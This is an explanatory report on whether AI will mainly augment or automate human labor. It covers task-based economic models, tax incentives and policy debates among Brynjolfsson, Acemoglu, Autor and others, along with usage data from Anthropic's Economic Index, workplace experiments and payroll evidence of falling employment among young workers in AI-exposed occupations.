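# Will AI mainly augment human labor or mainly automate it away?

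## What it means to augment or automate work

A technology automates work when it does something a worker used to do, and augments work when it leaves the task with the worker but helps her do more of it or do it better. Economists applied both ideas to looms, tractors and spreadsheets long before AI. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT introduced large language models (programs that read and write text) to the general public, lawyers, programmers and office staff have also faced the question of whether their work will be augmented or automated. A program that can draft a contract, for example, might help a lawyer or replace her.

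In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that people whom AI augments remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power over pay and politics, while those it can replace lose it. Some other economists expect markets to keep finding uses for people whatever machines can do, while others expect machines to eventually do everything more cheaply. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "automate" can refer to a task, a whole job or a single exchange with a chatbot.

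### A model built from tasks

The most exact definitions come from the task model, a standard way of describing production. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, adapts this model to AI. A task is a kind of work, such as contract review, and an instance is one performance of it, such as the review of one particular contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the example of a nurse. AI leaves some of her tasks unchanged, helps with others, takes over a few and creates some new ones.

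Either a worker or capital performs each instance of a task, whichever is cheaper. Capital includes software and the computers that run it. Automation means that AI performs the instance in place of a worker. Augmentation means that a worker still performs it, but AI makes her more productive. Displacement is the loss of tasks from workers to machines. It need not involve a layoff, since a worker who loses one task may fill the time with another. Technology also creates new tasks for people, which economists call reinstatement. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It starts at 60 percent in the model, a conventional figure for the United States.

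To find how much AI adds to productivity, start with the share of spending that pays for human work. Multiply it by the fraction of that work that AI affects, then by how often people actually use AI when they could, and then by the saving each time. In symbols:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ s_L × m × d × a

In their "substantial" scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 30 percent of tasks and is used in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 12 percent of all task instances in the economy. They set the gain per instance at 0.45 in logarithmic units, which means that AI cuts the cost of an instance by about 36 percent. With a labor share of 0.6, total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

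Nothing in the formula separates automation from augmentation. Suppose a contract review costs $100 of a lawyer's time. If the cost falls by 36 percent, the client saves $36, whether the lawyer now works faster or a program reads the contract alone. The difference lies in who receives the other $64. Under augmentation the lawyer earns it. Under automation it goes to the owners of the software and the machines, and if the program had saved the client only a dollar, they would collect $99. (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call that last case "so-so automation": workers lose the task and hardly anyone gains.)

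Automation therefore lowers the labor share, to a first approximation by (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d, where ψ is the share of AI-performed instances that AI automates rather than augments, and ρ is the number of new tasks for people per automated task. In the substantial scenario, ψ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.25, so the labor share falls by 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12, or almost 7 percent, which is about four percentage points. The model also treats tasks as complements. A cheap contract review, for example, is of limited use until somebody negotiates the deal. As machine work gets cheaper, a larger part of spending therefore goes to the work that people still do, which raises the labor share by about 2 percent. But machines also become more expensive as more firms want them, which shifts income to their owners and lowers the labor share by another 1.5 percent.

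The comparison below is between this case and one in which the same AI, with the same reach and savings, only augments labor. It is this report's own calculation from the first-order formulas of Korinek and colleagues, who do not make the comparison themselves.

| In 2030 | ψ = 0.75, ρ = 0.25 | ψ = 0 (all augmentation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in total factor productivity | about 3% | about 3% |
| Output per worker, against the path without AI | +8.6% | +4.9% |
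| Price of using capital, against the path without AI | +4.5% | +1.4% |
| Average wage, against the path without AI | +2.4% | +4.5% |
| Labor share | 56.4% | 59.7% |

These figures are approximations; in the paper's exact solution, the wage gain in the first column is 1.9 percent. Wages rise in both cases, but about half as much under automation, even though the economy is larger because people build machines that they otherwise wouldn't have built.

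The gap comes from the price of capital. Every automated task needs machines. Under the paper's assumptions, the supply of capital grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge, so a rush to automate bids up the price and the owners keep part of the gain. If the economy could supply any amount of capital at the old price, which is roughly how standard models treat the long run, wages would end about 5.4 percent up in both columns, and ψ would make no difference to pay. If the supply of capital responded much less to price, the wage in the first column could fall below the path without AI. With the example's numbers, this happens once that 3 percent drops below about 1.3 percent. It cannot happen in the second column. Within this framework, then, whether automation is bad for wages depends partly on how quickly the economy can build machines.

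Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is that the gain a is the same size for an automated and an augmented instance. Brynjolfsson, for one, would dispute this, since he thinks augmentation creates far more value. The second is that the technology fixes ψ and firms take it as given, so the model cannot predict whether companies will choose to build AI that automates work or AI that augments it.

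### Pilots and aircraft mechanics

Jet engines augmented pilots' work by the definition above. Pilots still flew the planes, and each delivered far more passenger-miles per hour. Brynjolfsson recounts that jets raised demand for air travel so much that the number of pilots grew. If the number of travellers had stayed fixed, airlines would have needed fewer pilots.

Augmentation could have reduced employment instead. Korinek and colleagues assume that when a task becomes 10 percent cheaper, customers buy only about 5 percent more of it, so about half of the labor that augmentation saves is no longer needed in that line of work. On their formulas, even the all-augmentation column of the table shrinks employment in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) by about 1.6 percent, against 4.5 percent in the other column. Demand for flights must have responded far more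 strongly to price, and rising incomes presumably helped.

Augmenting a task is therefore not necessarily good for employment in it. Economists call AI a complement to workers if more of it raises demand for them, and a substitute if more of it lowers that demand. Jets augmented pilots and were also a complement to them. A tool that tripled the output of people who write appeals against parking fines would augment them too, but the number of fines limits how many appeals are needed, so most of the writers would soon need other work.

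Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine two AI tools for the technicians who inspect and repair planes. The trade requires training and federal certification, and in 2024 it had 161,000 workers in the United States, with median pay of $79,000. One tool, the Automator, monitors the job through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and gives the wearer step-by-step instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow. The other, the Assistant, uses photographs and diagnostic data from a trained technician to recommend tests and procedures, and fills in the paperwork. The technician still needs to know the trade, but can take on harder faults.

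A person does the repair with either tool, so a definition based only on who performs the task would count both as augmentation. But their effects on pay are nearly opposite. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that expertise earns a good wage only if the work requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, mainly because controllers need years of training and guards need at most a few days. The Automator makes the mechanic's training unnecessary, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay to fall even if airlines hire more technicians in response. The Assistant lets mechanics do more with their training, although veterans might not welcome it because it lets novices compete with them sooner.

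The definition still works if diagnosis and turning the wrench count as separate tasks, because the Automator then automates the diagnosis. That is probably the right reading, but whether a tool augments or automates work then depends on where the analyst draws the line between tasks, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the line can go almost anywhere. They also doubt that augmentation in the plain sense is reliably good for workers. An electric cable stripper speeds up an electrician, but if the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less. The only type of technology they call unambiguously pro-worker is the type that creates new tasks, such as a third imagined tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft.

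David Autor and Neil Thompson generalized the point about expertise in 2025, arguing that automating a job's inexpert tasks raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating its expert tasks lowers it. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) applied the idea to records of how people use its AI model, Claude. Claude handles much of the difficult work of a travel agent, such as planning itineraries, but not printing tickets or collecting payments. For property managers, it does the bookkeeping but not the negotiating. If years of schooling are a fair measure of expertise, travel agents should become more numerous and worse paid, and property managers fewer and better paid. Schooling is a rough measure, though, since some work, such as wiring a circuit breaker, takes expertise but little formal education.

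### Measuring the split in practice

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025, is the best-known attempt to count automation and augmentation as they happen. Anthropic has Claude classify samples of anonymized conversations by how the person worked with it. The company describes the distinction as whether people prefer to "collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". Automation covers conversations in which someone hands over a task with little back-and-forth ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. Augmentation covers conversations in which someone works through a task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or asks it to check their work.

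The first report classified 57 percent of conversations as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. The 57 percent figure also appears in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), but Anthropic has since restated the split as 56 and 41 percent, with the rest fitting neither label. By August 2025, automation was slightly ahead, at about 49 percent to 47, and the share of conversations that simply handed Claude a task had risen from 27 to 39 percent in seven months. The shift had partly reversed by November 2025, when Anthropic counted 52 percent augmentation and 45 percent automation, and suggested that new features, such as memory across conversations, had led people back to working with the model. A newer version of Claude classified the November conversations, which may account for a little of the change.

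Those figures describe the chat website. Businesses also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, and about 75 percent of the interface's traffic in November 2025 was automation. For February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported slightly more augmentation in chat and a sharp fall in automation through the interface. By then, a large part of the interface traffic came from Claude Code, a product that does programming work largely by itself. Claude Code splits each job into many small requests, which the classifier labels one by one, so the fall does not necessarily mean that firms were using Claude more collaboratively.

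The most recent edition, from June 2026, has no new overall split in its main text, but it includes a comparison that makes the older numbers harder to interpret. When people produced a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, a similar product for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of exchange. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Anthropic found that the underlying requests were much alike, and that a gap in how much people delegate remained when the same model served both products. How people work with AI therefore depends heavily on which product they use. If work is moving out of chat, the split within chat could stay at 50-50 even during a large overall shift towards delegation.

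Even a perfect count of the tasks people delegate to AI would not show how many workers it displaces. Only 46 percent of the chat conversations in November 2025 were for work, and the rest were for coursework or personal use. A lawyer who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary has automated one instance of one task, and she may spend the hour she saves on another client. People also delegate some work that nobody would have paid for. Conversely, when a marketing manager works on a blog post with Claude over 13 rounds of revision, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if last year she would have hired a freelancer to write the post.

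People who lose work in such cases may never appear in the records. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The distinction also matters for the task model, because the lowest value of ψ that Korinek and colleagues consider, 0.5, is close to the automation share in the Index. Conversation style is being used there as a proxy for a transfer of income from workers to capital, and it may be a poor one.

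Brynjolfsson has changed his own vocabulary for a related reason. In 2022 he wrote as if augmentation made people and machines complements more or less by definition. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records with special attention to young workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use the Index to separate occupations where AI mostly replaces human effort from those where it mostly assists. Earlier versions called the second kind of use "augmentation", but the August 2026 version calls it "complementary usage". They explain that growth economists already use "labor-augmenting" for technology that multiplies effective labor, as if each pilot had become ten, and that this leaves open whether employers want more pilots or fewer. They want to study complementarity, so the new term is better, though the underlying data are still labels on conversations.

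AI exposure, the other common measure in this debate, is even cruder. It is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for. According to Anthropic, by February 2026 people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs. Counting tasks can overstate or understate how much of a job AI covers. Claude covers only two of a data entry clerk's nine tasks, but one of them, reading documents and typing in what they contain, fills most of the day. Exposure also doesn't indicate whether AI will automate the tasks or augment them, how demand will respond, or what new tasks will appear. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement from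 AI in the payroll data.

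## Whether incentives push AI towards automation

People choose the mix of automation and augmentation, which the task model takes as given. Engineers decide what to build, managers decide what to buy, and governments tax some of those choices more than others. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both think these choices produce more automation than is good for workers, and perhaps more than is good for output.

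### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson named the Turing Trap after Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. He argues that AI that imitates people can replace them, and that people whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and so cannot undo the result. Technologists, businesspeople and policymakers, he says, still all have reasons to favor this kind of AI.

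The premise about bargaining power depends on who controls knowledge. Whoever controls something production needs gets more of the proceeds and more say in decisions. For most of history, useful knowledge was in people's heads, so a company that wanted it had to hire them. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own and copy it, and no longer has to share proceeds or decisions with workers.

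In Brynjolfsson's argument, this is a trap because the losers can't reverse it. A fully automated economy could in principle pay everyone an income, but the recipients would have no work to withhold if the owners later cut the payments. He compares this with free trade, where the winners were supposed to compensate the losers and mostly didn't. The claim that the losers can't reverse it seems his weakest premise, because retired people also have no work to withhold, yet they have defended their pensions fairly well by voting. Brynjolfsson expects concentrated wealth to buy political power, which is plausible, but he asserts this more than he supports it.

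Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks are possible, which makes copying one a safe project for a graduate student. Managers like to replace a person with a machine in one task because the rest of the business can stay as it is and the saving is easy to measure. Labor is also the biggest cost in almost every company's budget. Governments, however, collect less tax from companies without staff. If two ventures each make a billion dollars in profit, but one has a thousand employees and the other has none, only the first brings in payroll taxes and taxes on wages.

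Brynjolfsson thinks all three groups are pursuing the harder and less valuable goal. To show why it is less valuable, he imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. The Greeks live in leisure, but their health and living standards are far below ours, because free pots and carts have limited value. Most of the value economies have created since then came from goods that even ancient kings did not have, and making those goods took new kinds of work. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

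Brynjolfsson's Daedalus story is good evidence that new goods matter more than cheaper old ones, but not that markets will neglect new goods. Inventing a popular product is a well-known way to get rich, and Brynjolfsson's own example of doing it right is Amazon, which reinvented bookselling for profit when it could have put robot cashiers in bookshops. The story also leaves out the automation of invention, since Daedalus automates every job except his own. Machines that could invent might have given the Greeks new goods without giving them any new work.

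To show that markets underinvest in augmentation, Brynjolfsson needs a separate argument about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. When a worker loses her livelihood, her family and town bear part of the cost, sometimes as alcoholism or crime, and her former employer doesn't compensate them. Training has the opposite problem, because a company that trains its staff to work with AI loses part of the benefit when they leave for a competitor. Both externalities favor automation. Brynjolfsson also mentions that markets handle innovation badly in general, but that does little to support his claim, because inventors of automating machines also fail to capture all the value they create.

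### So-so automation and the tax code

Acemoglu's argument applies even if nobody is infatuated with human-like machines, because a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it slightly more cheaply. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis, workers lose the task, which lowers demand for their labor. But costs also fall, which makes customers and firms richer and raises demand for labor in the work that remains. The loss of the task is just as large whether the machine saves 1 percent or 50 percent, while the compensating effect grows with the saving. Workers may therefore be worse off with a machine that saves a little than with one that saves a lot, at least while there is other work to do.

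If wages reflected what workers' time was worth elsewhere, a dollar that a firm saved by automating would also be a dollar saved for society, so even so-so automation wouldn't be wasteful. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that taxes make the firm's saving larger than society's. They estimate that the effective US tax rate on labor is between 25.5 and 33.5 percent, counting payroll tax, income tax and benefits that workers value at less than they cost. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

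Suppose a worker costs her employer $100 a day. She keeps $71.50 of that after a 28.5 percent tax, and her free time is worth exactly that much to her. A machine can do her work for $95 a day. The employer saves $5 by switching, but society spends $95 to free up $71.50 worth of her time. If she doesn't find other work, the switch leaves society $23.50 a day worse off.

In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4 percent. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38 percent of consumption, so by their estimates the tax bias affects employment much more than the country's overall welfare.

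Tax law has since moved further in the direction they warned about. A Brookings summary of the paper singled out its proposal to scale back "bonus depreciation", the rule that lets firms deduct much of a machine's cost immediately. The share they could deduct this way had fallen to 40 percent in 2025 and was due to reach zero in 2027, but the 2025 reconciliation act, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently set it at 100 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), this cut the rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent and the rate on off-the-shelf software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the 2020 paper because the methods differ, but the gap between tax rates on labor and machines has almost certainly widened.

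It is less clear how much the gap matters for AI. The Congressional Research Service expects the new write-offs to lower the cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent and raise investment by about 1.4 percent, both small changes. Its companion report, *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025), puts the effective tax rate on a firm's investment in its own workers' skills at 1.8 percent, the same as for software. Tax law therefore doesn't favor buying software over training people, although it still taxes the wages that the training makes possible.

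Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo cite an awkward finding by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato. Counties that stood to gain more from bonus depreciation ended up with 2 percent more employment than less exposed counties, and wages didn't change. This is compatible with the model, in which extra machines for tasks that firms automated long ago can create jobs around them. But it suggests that tax breaks for machines often don't subsidize replacing workers. Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes heavier taxes on automation, adds that a cashier replaced by self-checkout can do other productive work. Displaced workers in the model can also move to other tasks, but some stop working because the pay is lower.

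### How much automation saves

Whether AI automation is so-so depends on how much it saves. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving, much as the formula in the previous section does. About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. In those tasks, AI saves about 27 percent of labor costs, or 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a 0.66 percent gain in total factor productivity over the decade.

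The figure was 0.71 percent in an April 2024 draft. Acemoglu then lowered it to less than 0.55 percent because early experiments had tested AI on tasks with a clear measure of success, which much other work lacks. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about that draft, pointed out that 0.71 percent works out to about 0.07 percent a year, and suggested that a figure ten times higher would be plausible.

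The main objection is that the inputs are old. The exposure ratings date from 2023, the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models, and the 27 percent averages two experiments with early chatbots. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework but counted about 42 percent of jobs as potentially exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities. The "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues is a closer comparison because it uses the same four inputs. They report a gain of about 3 percent because they measure the saving in logarithmic units. The table uses plain percentages for both estimates, which lowers the scenario's gain to 2.6 percent.

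| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Korinek and colleagues, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those in which people use it | 23% | 40% |
| Saving in labor costs where they do | 27% | 36% |
| Labor's share of costs | about 54% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 2.6% |

None of the inputs differs by even a factor of two, but the result is almost four times as large. The newer inputs count only partly against Acemoglu. They raise the share of work that AI affects from 4.6 to 12 percent, which could mean far more displacement. But each point of productivity gain now comes with only about two-thirds as much affected work, so the automation is less "so-so". If AI has improved as much since 2023 as its users think, it is easier to argue that AI will displace many workers, but harder to argue that it will do so with almost no gain in productivity.

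### Why firms might choose the worse technology

In the February 2026 paper where they imagined the aircraft mechanics' tools, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also try to explain why companies don't build more of the good ones. For firms, their explanation is rents, which are wages above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays someone $120 a day because its most profitable product depends on what she knows, and she could earn $100 in another job. A machine that does her work for $110 saves the firm $10. But the economy has spent $110 to free up a worker who will produce $100 somewhere else, so it is $10 poorer. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, since a machine reduces their dependence on union members.

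This is probably the paper's strongest argument for a market failure. It explains why a profit-seeking firm would choose the less productive technology, and it would hold even if every AI researcher wanted to help workers.

The case against AI developers is weaker. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson observe that the leading AI companies already specialize in selling automation, that start-ups build what those companies will buy, and that tools which create new expertise can take years to develop. They also blame an ideology that treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human abilities, as the field's highest goal. At the launch of their paper, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said that government could not change course alone and that researchers' priorities had to change as well. But if tools that make workers more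 valuable were also more profitable, a competitor who didn't care about AGI could make money selling them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson concede that the market may correct itself in time, and that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes towards automation.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give a technical reason to think that companies are missing an opportunity to build AI that collaborates with workers. They argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool like a stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible, so unreliable AI is better suited to helping workers than to replacing them. This argument has weakened as models have improved.

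### One worker's automation, another's opportunity

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) dispute that what engineers intend AI to do determines how it affects workers. In their model, a job consists of one task that only skilled workers do well and another that anyone can do. In an invented example, a skilled worker who does both tasks produces and earns $100 a day, while two other people each earn $80 in another line of work. AI then takes over the skilled task, and any of the three can produce $90 a day after the costs of the AI and of splitting up the job. The skilled worker loses $10, the other two gain $10 each, and total pay rises from $260 to $270. If the model included only the skilled worker, which is roughly the case Acemoglu had studied, pay would only fall.

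Taxis are their best example. London drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation apps automated that skill and, together with digital dispatch, let almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. The same could happen in medicine if AI diagnosis let three million nurses do some of the work of 760,000 doctors. Conversely, computers and the internet did things that no human could, so they count as augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense, but they mostly raised the pay of educated people and displaced clerks and bookkeepers.

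The model depends on two optimistic assumptions, that customers will buy several times as much without the price falling and that AI never learns the second task. In the taxi trade, driverless cars are already taking over the driving. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves. If they do, the two newcomers would still earn about $80.

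Acemoglu and his co-authors could accept most of this. They call such tools "expertise-leveling" and already classify them as good for some workers and bad for others. They note that US taxi drivers' earnings fell from 67 percent of the average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. Their arguments about taxes and rents are unaffected, because those concern what firms buy, regardless of what the engineers intended. This is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's argument, because he wants researchers to change their aims.

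Joshua Gans returned to the subject in a 2026 newsletter post criticizing the pro-worker paper. The paper defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans objects that expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce, so spreading it tends to make it cheaper. Universal schooling made literacy cheaper in this way, and nobody calls schooling anti-worker. He wants economists to begin with a market failure, as they did with pollution, and he can't trace most of the paper's nine policies to one.

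Expertise can become less scarce and still gain value if demand for it grows faster than supply, and new tasks are supposed to create that demand. For example, the title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. The paper also does identify market failures, including rents and taxes, though Gans is right that a policy such as "building AI expertise in government" has little to do with either.

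But he is also right that the definition can't guide a regulator. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson praise an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities and criticize the app through which Amazon manages its delivery drivers, but they guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in the employer's intention. If so, an official who had to approve one and discourage the other couldn't tell them apart by inspecting the technology. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that officials know less than businesses about where a technology will lead. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service.

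Autor, who co-wrote the pro-worker paper, is closer to its critics than the dispute suggests. In a 2024 essay he argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with some training, such as nurse practitioners, make decisions now reserved for doctors and other elite professionals. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have nearly the same hope for medicine. Autor differs from them mainly in doubting that companies will build such tools unprompted, and at the launch he asked only for "steering it modestly", according to The Hamilton Project. The American Medical Association has resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners for decades, so part of the obstacle isn't technological.

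### Taxes, robots and worker voice

If incentives favor automation, the obvious remedy is to tax labor and capital more equally, as Brynjolfsson and the pro-worker paper both recommend. Governments could raise taxes on machines or lower them on wages. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, disputes the tax comparison and argues that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. That warning is a serious one, because workers generally do better when the economy can build machines cheaply. Lower taxes on wages, such as the larger earned income tax credit Brynjolfsson suggests, would avoid this problem but reduce government revenue. In 2025 Congress cut taxes on machines instead.

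A robot tax is meant to be more precise. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that, with other taxes unchanged, the best one would be 10.15 percent on machines in tasks that people could do almost as cheaply. Firms would then automate only where a machine cut costs by more than that. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points. But the tax office would need to know which task each machine performs and whether a person would otherwise have done it. That is hard to establish for a welding robot, and it looks hopeless for an AI subscription that a lawyer uses to draft one contract and to check her own work on the next. The 2026 paper does not include a robot tax among its nine policies, and proposes equal tax treatment of hiring, training, equipment and software.

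It does include worker voice, meaning a formal role for employees and unions in deciding how employers use AI, along with safety rules on untested systems and intrusive surveillance. Hollywood's screenwriters had welcomed word processors, but in 2023 they went on a long strike partly over AI, which threatened the skill they are paid for. But stronger unions can also raise rents, which by the paper's own reasoning tempt firms to automate. Existing workers may also use their influence against newcomers, as doctors have done with nurse practitioners. And while a union can bargain over layoffs, the companies that Anthropic interviewed mostly hired fewer people instead, and the applicants they turned away had no union to represent them.

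## What experiments and employment records show so far

The first good measurements of AI at work came from experiments in which some workers had a chatbot and others didn't. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two short writing tasks typical of their jobs. Half received access to ChatGPT before the second task. That group finished the second task about 40 percent faster than the others, and graders from the same professions scored their work 18 percent higher. Those who did badly on the first task gained the most.

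Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT mostly replaced their participants' effort and did little to complement their skills. Many participants pasted the assignment into ChatGPT and submitted its output. By the plain definition this was still augmentation, because a person handed in every text. But if drafting and editing count as separate tasks, AI automated the drafting.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers, and the staff could edit or ignore them. Among 5,172 workers, access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The newest and least skilled workers gained far more, while the most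 experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Workers with the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as those with six months' experience and no assistant.

The novices improved because the assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the company's best people. It is a small example of the process Brynjolfsson worries about in *The Turing Trap*, in which knowledge moves out of workers' heads and into software that a company owns. (Early results from this study and from Noy and Zhang's are also where Acemoglu got his 27 percent saving in labor costs.)

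### Where AI made the work worse

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. On one set of tasks, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch, consultants using it finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent better. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 percent, and the rest by 17 percent.

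The researchers then set a problem they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed how the numbers should be read. About 84 percent of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it. Current models would probably solve that problem, but the tendency to accept a well-written wrong answer may last longer because it comes from the people using the model.

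Novices don't always gain the most. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners had asked about harder problems. A support worker gets a suggested reply to a customer's question, but a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, and people who already do that well seem to benefit more from AI.

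Results vary most in programming. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took, and less experienced programmers appeared to gain more. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks in software they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

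The two trials may have reached different results because Peng's freelancers wrote a small program from scratch, while METR's developers had knowledge of their large projects that the AI tools of early 2025 lacked. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the original developers took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore best read as evidence about the tools available then, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

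All of these experiments measure what workers produce while they keep their jobs. Suppose a support center has 100 people and AI makes each of them 15 percent more productive. If the number of customers with problems stays the same, the center now needs 87 people, but if better service attracts enough new customers, it needs more than 100. The experiments can't show which will happen. They also can't show whether a company will keep hiring the novices who gain so much from the tool, or give the tool to its senior staff and stop hiring novices.

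### The missing young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to answer that question from employment records. They use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

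Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group grew by 4 percent, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore put young people's employment in exposed occupations 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

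This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Such a gap can grow without dismissals if firms stop replacing young workers, since people in their early twenties soon turn 26.

The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to automate. Under the Anthropic Economic Index's labels, each additional standard deviation of automating use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. The labels are rough, but pure noise would be unlikely to produce such a clear pattern by age.

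These results and the experiments' finding that novices usually gained the most could both be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals, and complements tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. If so, an assistant that gives a new employee six months' worth of know-how gives the same know-how to her supervisor, who used to pass routine work down to her. The assistant would make novices more productive once hired, but the firm would have less need to hire them.

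### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

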